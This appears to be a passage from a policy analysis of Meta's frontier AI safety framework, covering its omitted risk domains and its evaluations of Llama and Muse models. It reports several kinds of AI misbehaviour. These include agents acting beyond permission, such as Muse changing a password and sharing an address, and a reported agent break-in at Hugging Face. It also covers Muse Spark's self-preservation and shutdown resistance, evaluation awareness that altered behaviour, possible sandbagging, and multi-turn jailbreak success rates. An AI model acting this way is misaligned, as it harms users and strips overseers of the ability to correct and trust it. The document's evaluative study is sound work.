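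1. The model saturates benchmarks in each domain within six months of their public release.
2. The pattern holds, within 18 months, for two or more of each domain's newest benchmarks.

Two natural candidates are FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. A model that saturated both within six months of their release would have only one qualifying benchmark in mathematics and one in agentic tasks or multimodal reasoning. It would need a second in each, and at least eight in total if Meta counted all four of its example domains.

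Meta did not say what score counts as "saturates", and the two benchmarks show how much depends on that. On hard mathematics, a few faulty problems can keep a perfect solver below 100%. On interactive games, the software that connects the model to the game can change the score considerably. Meta's wording also refers to "the model", so it is unclear whether a rival's success would count if Meta's own model did worse.

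The speed at which models saturate benchmarks is an uncertain measure of whether AI development is accelerating. If benchmark designers respond to rapid progress by writing much harder problems, models may take longer to saturate them even while development accelerates. If designers misjudge the difficulty and publish an easy benchmark, models will saturate it quickly even though development has not sped up.

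The test may also produce a result too late. If the 18 months refer to release dates, the second benchmark could appear a year and a half after the first, and a model could saturate it six months after that. Evaluators might then wait two years for confirmation that development had outpaced them. Meta could learn more, and sooner, by measuring how much its own AI systems speed up its research, and it lists this kind of tracking among its near-term mitigations. Success on the research tasks could also be enough for a finding without the benchmark test.

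### Whether the exclusion was reasonable

Meta explained the addition only briefly. It wrote in an April 2026 post that as models became more advanced, it was evaluating how they performed "when given greater autonomy" and whether the controls on that behaviour worked. This reason is consistent with the abilities of Muse Spark, which Meta presented the same day in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and which could use tools and coordinate several AI agents. New regulation and Meta's move towards closed releases may also have contributed.

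The exclusion was arguably reasonable in February 2025. Meta wanted thresholds it could apply, and a threshold for loss of control would have depended on tests that hardly existed. Experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. Yann LeCun, one of Meta's best-known scientists until he left in 2025, doubted that the dominant approach to AI could go very far. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, before he left, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." There is no evidence that his view shaped the framework, but it shows that scepticism was respectable inside the company. Meta said from the start that it might add new domains, and it did so at the first revision.

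This case has two weak points. First, the limits of Meta's technology in 2025 were a poor reason to leave a risk out. The framework covered "forthcoming" models, and Meta stressed that its outcomes did "not reflect current capabilities of our models". The framework included novel biological weapons on that basis, and it could have included other dangers that Meta's models did not yet pose. LeCun's doubt about human-level intelligence does not change this, since a system could fall well short of that level and still interfere with a monitor.

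Second, Meta could have named the risk before it had a test. According to METR, Magic, which develops coding models, listed AI research and autonomous replication among its threat models, roughly described the abilities that would require strong protections, and committed to developing detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models. By a count of METR's entries for December 2025, eight of the twelve companies with published policies covered automated research, loss of control or a close equivalent. Meta was one of the four that covered none of them. The eight had no better science to work with, but they accepted vaguer thresholds. Vague thresholds have drawbacks, but including a risk even in vague terms commits a company to look for it.

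Meta's decision not to set a measurable threshold in February 2025 was therefore defensible, but leaving the subject off the list entirely was harder to justify, even given what Meta knew at the time.

Events in 2026 made the omission look worse, though they can't show what Meta should have known in 2025. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in an attack involving more than 1,000 agents, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'* (2026). This was a failure of control as well as a cyberattack. Nobody had told the models to attack the company, so the break-in would have had no threat actor under Meta's 2025 definitions. It still doesn't meet Meta's definition of loss of control, because nothing suggests that people permanently lost the power to stop the agents.

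A Meta model also reportedly entered another company's systems during a test, according to a disclosure in August 2026. If so, this would be the most relevant event, because it would concern Meta's own technology. But searches found neither the disclosure nor a detailed account of it, so it is unclear how the model got in or whether anyone had instructed it to attack.

Better-documented incidents are much smaller and involve Muse, Meta's personal agent. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports, citing two unnamed people, that Muse changed a user's password without permission in a test before its release in September 2026. After the release, it gave a user's address to a seller without permission. The newspaper's sources said Zuckerberg had judged Muse ready despite the risks because he feared losing ground to a start-up. A Meta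 spokesperson disputed that account of his motives and said the company had delayed Muse for several months to get it right.

Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, and people could correct both mistakes. But they show how far Meta's products had moved from the chatbots of early 2025 towards systems that act on their own. In October, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertised models that keep working towards a goal when a task gets hard and try other approaches. That persistence can help a user with a confusing insurance form, but it is undesirable when the obstacle is a safeguard. Meta trained the models to check with the user before doing anything important, and Help Net Security reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions.

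The Irish Times reports that Zuckerberg played down warnings about loss of control in October and argued that each laboratory should be responsible for the safety of its own models. Adding the domain did not mean that Meta's leadership had become alarmed. If each laboratory is responsible for its own models, a great deal depends on the thresholds it sets. Meta's April framework still had no threshold for containment, and the July escape was above all a containment failure.

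## Nuclear and radiological weapons, and persuasion

The main text of Meta's 2025 framework doesn't mention nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or persuasion, and Meta gave no specific reason for leaving any of them out. Nuclear weapons seem to fit Meta's criteria much better than fraud does, because a nuclear explosion would immediately kill a huge number of people.

In April 2026, Meta listed nuclear and radiological risks as emerging and argued for keeping nuclear weapons off the main list. It still did not mention persuasion.

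### Materials and information

Meta argued that access to materials is "a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk", and that access to the expert-level information an AI model could provide is not. Even with good advice, a group can't build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have produced these in quantity, in large and expensive plants, and they guard what they have.

The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s supports Meta on this point. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a design that experts found credible. A lack of expert advice is therefore probably not the main thing that has kept terrorists from building a bomb.

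But information can matter even when materials are the main obstacle. A group's overall chance of success is the chance that it obtains enough material multiplied by the chance that it can then build a working weapon. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and a model raises the second from 20% to 40%, the overall chance doubles from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. The risk remains tiny, as Meta's argument implies, but for a weapon that would kill 100,000 people, the increase amounts to 20 expected deaths per serious attempt.

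These invented figures probably overstate the effect. A group with the money and contacts to obtain plutonium could usually recruit physicists too, so *k* would already be high before it consulted a model.

Meta's argument is weaker where a model could help an attacker obtain the material itself. Meta says its scenarios take account of states as well as other attackers, and a state that wants a bomb can try to make its own material. Enrichment is largely an engineering problem, so a lack of expert information is part of what holds such a state back. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to other countries. An AI agent could also do more than give advice, for example by helping a buyer run the front companies that hide illegal purchases.

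Attackers may also need restricted materials for chemical and biological weapons, but both editions of Meta's framework cover those weapons and let evaluators account for this barrier when they rate a model. The barrier is lower in biology, because a small sample of a living organism can multiply, unlike plutonium. Scarce material is still a reason to expect low ratings for nuclear risk, but it isn't obviously a reason to leave that risk unrated.

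Another of Meta's reasons, which applies to all its emerging risks, is that the evaluation methods are too immature. If that is the obstacle, nuclear risk should enter the framework once somebody builds good tests, whereas a better test of a model's knowledge would change little if the obstacle is materials. Meta promised only to keep talking to experts about "whether and how" to evaluate these risks, so it may not have decided which obstacle matters more.

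### Radiological devices

Meta's sentence about materials refers only to nuclear risk, and the argument would not work for radiological weapons. Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and factories use them to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. The caesium contaminated about 250 people and killed four of them.

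Meta has given no other argument specific to radiological weapons, but it could make two. A radiological weapon would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear or high-impact biological one. It also requires less expertise, so a model might add little to what an attacker could already do.

Whether the lower death toll justifies the omission depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In a survey of its members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which treats an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. A radiological attack on a city centre would be unlikely to kill that many people, but it might cause that much economic damage if the authorities had to evacuate and clean whole districts. Meta's standard for cyberattacks is looser. "Significant financial loss" has been enough since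 April 2026, and a radiological attack could easily cause that.

The argument about expertise is more convincing, but it is a prediction about how an uplift study would turn out, and Meta has not published such a study for radiological weapons.

### What Meta tested under the CBRNE label

Meta's documents about individual models used the label CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Of these, its 2025 framework covered only chemical and biological. Llama 4 came out two months after the framework, and its model card named "CBRNE helpfulness", child safety and help with cyberattacks as critical risk areas, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, which records provisions from companies' documents.

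The label reveals little about what Meta tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclosed about such tests. Its entry for Meta is "Yes ('CBRNE') - but no details provided", and it found no quantitative results. Meta had reported expert-designed evaluations and red teaming without describing them. For another developer, the comparison lists assessments led by biological, radiological and nuclear specialists. Meta may have tested Llama 4's nuclear knowledge, but outsiders can't tell from its disclosures.

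Meta may never have done much testing for the nuclear part of the CBRNE label. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it named cybersecurity, catastrophic risks and child safety as areas of red teaming. The model card also had a heading for CBRNE, but the uplift test Meta described under it covered only chemical and biological weapons.

Meta was already concentrating its uplift testing on chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds the framework later included, about half a year before it published the framework. The framework therefore narrowed the label more clearly than it narrowed the testing.

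Meta's content rules also covered more than its framework did. Llama Guard 4 is a separate model that checks prompts and answers for forbidden material. *LLaMA Guard 4*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reproduces its hazard list, in which the category "Indiscriminate Weapons" covers nuclear, radiological and high-yield explosive weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. A filter like this can block an answer about fission bombs, but it can't oblige Meta to reconsider releasing a model, as a threshold can. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also choose not to run the filter.

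### Other developers and classified knowledge

Several developers kept nuclear and radiological weapons in scope. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups them with chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and describes safeguards that should make the model refuse requests that lower the barriers to developing any of them. xAI said it aimed to prevent serious injury to people, property or national security interests. These safeguards are a weaker commitment than a threshold with its own tests, since adding another weapon to a list of refusals takes fairly little work.

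According to the Frontier Model Forum, a consensus is emerging that frameworks should cover CBRN threats as a group. The Forum reasons that AI could give people with few resources abilities that only a few well-resourced actors have had until now. A model might provide specialised knowledge, identify novel agents or improve production methods.

These examples fit chemistry and biology better than nuclear weapons. An attacker doesn't need a new kind of fission bomb, and Meta considers producing the material to be the bottleneck. Some companies may have adopted CBRN as a familiar category without working out a separate nuclear scenario. The consensus is also loose. The Forum says only that each member covers risks in at least two of three broad domains: CBRN, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour. Meta met that standard in 2025 without covering nuclear weapons. OpenAI, another member, moved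 nuclear and radiological risk to a list of research subjects in April 2025, much as Meta did a year later.

Secrecy makes nuclear risk unusually hard for a company to test. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. People who write a test need to know the right answers, and most staff at an AI company have no security clearance. Without it, they might not be able to tell whether a design that a model confidently described would work. Meta acknowledged in 2026 that it needs government officials to assess certain kinds of risk, though it did not say which kinds.

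Anthropic has worked on this problem with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the country's warheads. The agency tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk, and in 2025 the two presented a filter meant to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or history. Anthropic sought the partnership because it thought a private company would struggle to assess the risk alone, given how sensitive the information is.

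Classified knowledge is therefore a good reason for Meta to move slowly on nuclear risk, but a weaker reason to have no testing plan, because at least one government has been willing to do the part of the testing that companies can't.

### Physical autonomy

Physical autonomy, another of the emerging risks, is closer to becoming a full domain. The sample outcome Meta has published for it is large-scale death, injury or property damage from the operation of physical systems. Meta is concerned about drone swarms and also about AI that runs water treatment plants or power grids, because the AI might act maliciously by itself or an attacker might exploit it.

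Meta has also outlined how it could test models. If a model flew a simulated drone to its target, Meta might then run a controlled test with real machines. It might test models only with publicly available supporting software, on the assumption that attackers with much better private tools could build specialised models anyway. Meta has published no outcome, scenario or test outline for nuclear and radiological risk.

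### Persuasion under the four criteria

Persuasion means using a model to change what people believe or do. Meta's definitions do not rule it out, although they once ruled out loss of control. A government that uses a model for propaganda is a threat actor even under the 2025 definitions. If Meta considered persuasion, the four criteria are the most likely reason it left persuasion out, but Meta has not published an assessment of it.

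Suppose, for example, that ten million people vote in an election and one candidate leads by 100,000. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes, so just over 50,000 switches would change the result. If one in 50 conversations with an AI system causes such a switch, a campaign would need about 2.5 million conversations. At an invented price of ten cents each, they would cost $250,000. Getting 2.5 million voters to talk to the system would be harder than paying for the conversations.

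Persuasion on this scale could easily count as net new under Meta's criterion, which takes scale and cost into account. Propaganda is old, but nobody can hold millions of individual conversations at that price without AI.

The other criteria are harder to meet. Testers can measure whether a conversation changes somebody's mind, but simulating how rival campaigns and the press would respond, or what a different government would do in office, is much harder. Meta accepts partial simulations elsewhere, but a successful break-in is much closer to the harm in Cyber 1 than a changed opinion is to a catastrophe.

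A manipulated election would be a serious harm, but not catastrophic in Meta's sense unless something far worse followed. Persuading a few powerful people may lead to catastrophe more directly. For example, a model that convinced a military leader that an attack was under way could help start a war.

Persuasion fits least well with the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Beliefs usually change over weeks or years, opponents can answer false claims, and voters can remove a government at the next election. But a war can't be undone, and a government that wins by manipulation might abolish later elections. Still, persuasion generally looks like one of the gradual or partly remediable harms that Meta assigned to other company processes in 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also separates the framework's domains from wider matters of content safety and behaviour.

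According to the Frontier Model Forum, countries generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, while cultural factors may affect how people see other AI risks. Nearly everyone agrees that a nerve agent attack is a catastrophe, but people disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulation. A company that set a threshold for persuasion would have to take a position, which may be another reason for companies to be wary.

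### Manipulation for money

Meta does cover persuasion for fraud, since its scam scenario includes winning a victim's trust. In April 2026, it also gave a new example of an enabling capability for Cyber 1, the ability to write personalised phishing messages on a massive scale with a high success rate.

Whether the framework applies therefore depends on the aim of the persuasion. A model that persuades 100,000 people to send their savings to a criminal is within scope, but no outcome on Meta's list covers the same model using the same skill to persuade 100,000 people not to vote. Many scams are also slow and partly remediable, so those features can't fully explain the difference.

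Meta's loss-of-control scenarios have a similar gap. They concern models that disable or evade monitors, and they do not mention a model that persuades its human supervisor to give it more access. Evaluators could perhaps treat a deceived supervisor as a corrupted monitor, but Meta's examples of enabling capabilities do not include persuasion.

### What a persuasion experiment could show

Researchers could test how persuasive an AI system is by asking it and a team of professional canvassers to raise real donations from similar groups of people. This would be a better test than a survey, because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting differently.

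If the AI system raised much more than the professionals, the case that AI persuasion is net new would be stronger, because it would be harder to argue that a campaign could achieve the same effect by hiring skilled people.

Even a result like that would not show that persuasion can cause a catastrophe. Giving to a cause is small and usually harmless, and a model that is good at raising donations may be much less able to change a firm political belief or start a war. The main objections to including persuasion, which concern severity and immediacy, would largely remain.

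The experiment would be more useful for assessing the risk of fraud, because scammers also need to persuade strangers to give them money. It could be a starting point for one of the fraud tests that Meta has yet to write, although handing over life savings is a much larger step than making a donation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two of Meta's rivals changed their positions on persuasion in 2025, in opposite directions. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April, after adopting criteria for inclusion that closely resemble Meta's, including the requirements that a risk be net new and that its harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its decision suggests that a company applying Meta's criteria in good faith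 could reasonably exclude persuasion.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September of the same year. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a plausible result. This definition does not count every persuasive model as dangerous, and it lets the company include manipulation without first identifying a particular election or war as the outcome, which would be harder under Meta's approach.

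Meta had a fair case for giving persuasion no threshold, but not for leaving it off the list of emerging risks. A risk only has to be potentially catastrophic, worth investigating and currently too hard to evaluate properly to make that list. Persuasion meets those conditions about as well as nuclear risk does, and researchers can test it without security clearances. The October framework could have added it, but according to Help Net Security, the model card for Muse Wonder still covered only the three domains from April 2026.

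## What Meta's assessments of its own models found

Before it had a framework, Meta tested whether its models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It published those tests in July 2024, about six months before the framework's first edition. The table covers Meta's main releases from then until October 2026.

| Model | Framework named | Risks assessed | Meta's finding | Release |
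|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | None existed | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | No significant uplift | Open weights |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Not in the published passage on critical risks | CBRNE, child safety, cyberattack | No risk level in that passage | Open weights |
| Code World Model, September 2025 | 2025 framework | Its two domains | Moderate | Open weights |
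| Muse Spark, April 2026 | April 2026 framework | Its three domains | Chemical and biological risk high before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Closed, in Meta's assistant |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Unclear | Content safety and agentic risk, at least | No known risk level | Open weights |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | October 2026 framework | The same three domains as Muse Spark | High chemical and biological risk not ruled out without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Closed, through Meta's products and programming interface |

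### Hacking and attack planning with Llama 3

For its cyber uplift study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes two one-hour stages on Hack The Box, a service that hosts practice machines for hackers. In the first stage, participants could search the internet but had no language model. In the second, they attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. Meta counted how many phases of the attack they completed, from scouting the network to gaining wider access rights, and timed each phase.

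With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases of either challenge. Meta concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The study can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Results varied so widely between people that it could detect only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone also worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice from the first hour could have made the model look more helpful than it was, while meetings that cut into the second hour could have made it look less helpful. If Meta had given half the participants the model first, it could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model.

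Meta also had the Llama 3 models attack a Windows machine by themselves. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model made 23. Both scouted the network well but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. Wan and colleagues warned that attackers who fine-tuned the model, or gave it better prompts and tools, might have more success.

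Another test covered deception, which Meta later made part of its fraud outcome. The models tried to persuade simulated victims to do unsafe things, such as open a malicious file. The largest Llama 3 model succeeded 14% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 24%, according to a judge model. But the 70-billion-parameter model also played both the victim and the judge, so its higher score may only reflect skill at persuading a copy of itself. Four people rated a small sample of the conversations, and their scores correlated strongly with the automated ones. This gives some support to the automated scoring, but it doesn't show that real victims would behave like the simulated ones.

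The study of chemical and biological weapons was closer to Meta's later framework. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, including how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience, much like the small cells in CB 1. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, calculation software and several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success.

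Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or for chemical and biological weapons separately. It judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from attacks with these weapons. Meta stated that the sample was large enough for statistical analysis, but it did not include the number of teams or their scores in its account of the study, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the study might have missed. The study assessed written plans, and a team that writes a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

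Both uplift studies fall within the two domains that Meta chose about six months later. This fits the "plausible" criterion, because Meta already knew that it could simulate attacks in both domains. But it doesn't prove that Meta chose those domains because it had tests for them, since most other developers worried about the same dangers.

### Llama 4

According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the Llama 4 release, Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training.

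An assessment under the framework should end in a risk level. The passage on critical risks that ConductAtlas reproduces from the model card gives no risk level or threat scenario and doesn't mention the framework. Elsewhere in the card, Meta told developers to test the safety of their applications before deploying them.

Meta may have assigned Llama 4 a risk level internally, but it did not publish test results like those for Llama 3. Llama 4 was Meta's first major release under the framework, yet it came with less public evidence on the risks the framework covers than Llama 3, which was released before the framework existed.

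One possible explanation is that Meta didn't consider Llama 4 a frontier model, so the framework didn't apply. Meta has not said this, and five months later it applied the framework to a much smaller model, which fits poorly with this explanation.

### Code World Model and its open rivals

That smaller model was Code World Model, which writes and analyses computer code and has 32 billion parameters. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) assessed it in both domains of the 2025 framework. Meta reissued the assessment under the same title in May 2026, with the same conclusion.

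Song and colleagues ran the same tests on Code World Model and on three models that anyone could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. If Code World Model did no better than these, releasing it would add little to the danger. Leaving out closed models made the comparison more cautious, because the strongest closed models would have made Code World Model look even weaker.

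The cyber tests related to Cyber 1 and Cyber 2. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, with ten attempts at each, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. The evaluators also used ten practice machines from Hack The Box. They told the models what kinds of flaw to look for and supplied the result of any step a model failed, but none of the four models fully broke into any of the machines. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models on a realistic corporate network, the target in Cyber 1. This matters little here, because a model that can't take over one machine with hints is unlikely to take over a whole corporate network.

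The biological results are harder to interpret. The table gives the scores on three written tests of practical knowledge.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% |
| Virology | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48.1% |

Code World Model did about as well as the experts on written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and worse than every other model. A company with an absolute threshold might have investigated further after such a result. Under Meta's method, the result was reassuring because gpt-oss-120b was already better. The scores don't show that the model is dangerous, since laboratory work takes much more than answering written questions.

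Meta rated Code World Model as moderate risk and published its weights. On the model card, Meta concluded that the model did not significantly increase the risk of enabling threat scenarios compared with existing models.

The most serious gap is that Song and colleagues did not test what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harmful purposes. They assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for an open-weight model, because only one person has to remove the safeguards and share the altered copy for everyone else to download it. Song and colleagues called such tests valuable, noted that OpenAI had explored them for its own open model, and said they intended to add them later.

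The tests also covered only four of the framework's six outcomes, leaving out fraud and the development of novel biological weapons. The chemical and biological tests focused on biology. These omissions probably did not affect the rating, because the model was weak and designed for programming.

Song and colleagues went beyond the framework in one respect, by testing whether the model tends to misbehave, using MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. By the stricter of two measures, Code World Model was honest 44.8% of the time if users saw only its final answers, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Prompting Code World Model to reason about conflicting instructions raised its score by about 12 percentage points.

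Meta also tested whether the model resists correction and whether it seeks power. Meta reported that nothing concerning had emerged, but withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. The company was already doing some work on loss of control in 2025, but because the framework had no domain for that risk, the results did not affect the model's risk level.

### Muse Spark under three domains

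In April 2026, Meta assessed Muse Spark in all three domains of its new framework, and the results for chemical and biological risk were more concerning. The model scored 49.7% on the virology test, more than twice the experts' score in the earlier assessment, though Meta may have used a different version of the test. On tests of the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, it scored 66.7% for chemical threats and 50% for biological ones. Meta could not rule out that a public release would contribute materially to one of its threat scenarios, so it rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards.

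The change in baseline may have decided this rating. One open-weight model, which Meta did not name, scored 53.3% and 56.3% on the same two bottleneck tests. In 2025 Meta could have rated Muse Spark moderate by arguing, as it had for Code World Model, that the model added little to what people could already download, but the new baseline ruled that argument out.

Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse. The deployed system scored 98% on BioTIER, a refusal test on which the framework suggests a minimum score of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%. Meta judged the residual risk moderate or lower and released the model in its assistant.

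The safeguards are less certain to stop a patient attacker. In a general test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test was not specifically about weapons, so it doesn't contradict the BioTIER score, but somebody seeking help with a weapon could use the same methods.

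In cybersecurity, Muse Spark solved an average of 65.4% of Cybench challenges with one attempt at each, while Code World Model solved 25% with ten attempts at each. More attempts cannot lower a score, so Muse Spark very probably passed the framework's 75% trigger for harder tests. Muse Spark did much worse on complex attacks and completed none of the ten scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower. Meta also measured skill at manipulating people, which is relevant to the fraud outcome, and Muse Spark scored higher than three open-weight models.

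Meta also rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, Muse Spark scored 15.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, though Meta saw signs that Opus had memorised some winning solutions. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing worse at its main task. Meta concluded that the model could neither speed up AI research beyond people's ability to evaluate it nor reliably undermine automated monitoring.

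The result on Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, deserves more attention than this rating suggests. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, just under the framework's illustrative limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta acknowledged signs of self-preservation and resistance to shutdown, but called them acceptable. The limit applies only to models that reach certain capability checkpoints, so it may not have applied to Muse Spark. There is no evidence that Meta set the limit with this score in mind, but two competitors had shown that a much stricter limit was achievable.

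Meta rated later versions similarly. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents work on a problem together and places it at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the high level before mitigation, and Meta released it with safeguards, as it had Muse Spark.

### Apollo Research's finding

Meta gave Apollo Research, an independent organisation that studies deception by AI models, access to Muse Spark for testing. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. For instance, it may write in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial.

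A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Meta found evidence that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Most of them used publicly available material, so Muse Spark may have recognised it.

In Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found insufficient evidence that it deliberately underperformed. These results support the capability ratings fairly well, but they depend partly on what the model writes down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model might adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

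Another of Meta's results seems to conflict with Apollo's, but the two tests probably measure different things. When evaluators prompted models for signs of evaluation awareness, Muse Spark scored 42.9%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.4%. Muse Spark may be no better than other models at recognising a test when prompted, but much more likely to bring the subject up unprompted. If so, some of those models may be just as aware of being tested but mention it less often.

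### Muse Glimmer and Muse Wonder

In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, but Meta had released the weights of Code World Model in between. Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the firm's general index of ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship at the time.

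The safety information in Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes entries on content safety and agentic risk, but neither is a domain of the framework. It is unclear whether Meta also assessed Glimmer for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

Meta may not have had to, if Glimmer fell below the framework's training limit of 10^26 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters would therefore need this many tokens to reach the limit:

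10^26 / (6 × 3 × 10^10) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14

That is about 560 trillion tokens, far more than the tens of trillions that developers of similar models have reported. Glimmer would then count as frontier only if it passed the comparative test, for instance because it was likely to match Muse Spark in chemistry and biology. Its general score makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because a model may be better at biology than at most other things. The answer matters more for Glimmer than for Muse Spark because Glimmer's weights are public.

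Muse Wonder's results in October were similar to Muse Spark's. According to Help Net Security, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the risk in all three domains moderate or lower with them. Meta promised a full report with further evaluations "soon", but searches did not find one, so outsiders have very little of the evidence behind these ratings.

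In April, Meta committed to publishing a preparedness report with each release of a frontier model, but people could use Muse Wonder before the full report existed. Meta may have relaxed the commitment in its October framework, or it may consider the model card enough.

### What two domains left unmeasured

Comparing the reports on Code World Model and Muse Spark shows most clearly what the third domain added. Meta did not report whether Code World Model could do AI research, evade a monitor, recognise an evaluation or deliberately perform badly, but it reported on all of these for Muse Spark.

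Tests for deliberate underperformance also matter in the other two domains. Song and colleagues could take Code World Model's poor score on a hacking challenge at face value only by assuming that the model was trying. They saw some models describe an attack in general terms without carrying it out, and suspected that safety training was the cause. A model that held back strategically might produce the same low score. Assuming that the model was trying was reasonable for a model this weak, but the assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

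The number of domains explains only some of the difference. Muse Spark was far more capable and went into a consumer product, so it would have deserved a longer assessment under any framework. Even without a third domain, Meta published results on Code World Model's honesty, and it could have published more about the model's tendencies. Since April 2026, though, Meta has had to rate loss of control, even if it considers the research immature or the results hard to interpret.

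### Meta as examiner

In all these assessments, Meta chose the tests, ran most of them, decided what the results meant and decided whether to release its own product. Its 2025 threshold, "significant uplift", made the judgement especially flexible because "significant" has two meanings. A statistician calls a result significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, which depends partly on how many people took part. An official worried about terrorism would call uplift significant if it made attacks noticeably more likely. The 22% gain among the 31 novices in the Llama 3 study was not statistically significant, but the same gain among several thousand probably would be. A company that relied on the statistical meaning could get a reassuring result just by running a small study.

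Fortune (2026) reports that Meta was accused of manipulating test results for an earlier model, and quotes a former Meta executive who denied in April 2025 that the company had trained on test questions. A company has a reason to seek high scores when it wants its product to look capable. When it tests for dangerous abilities, low scores are more convenient, and evaluators can get them by not trying hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

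Meta has a reasonable answer to this. For Code World Model, Song and colleagues tried various prompts and reported the highest score in each area. They also gave models ten attempts at each hacking challenge and listed the weaknesses of their tests. Meta has promised that its reports will disclose where its evaluations fell short, and the Muse Spark report largely does so. Meta also rated its own flagship high risk and published both Apollo's finding and an Agentic Misalignment score far worse than those of two rivals, which a company intent on hiding bad news would be unlikely to do.

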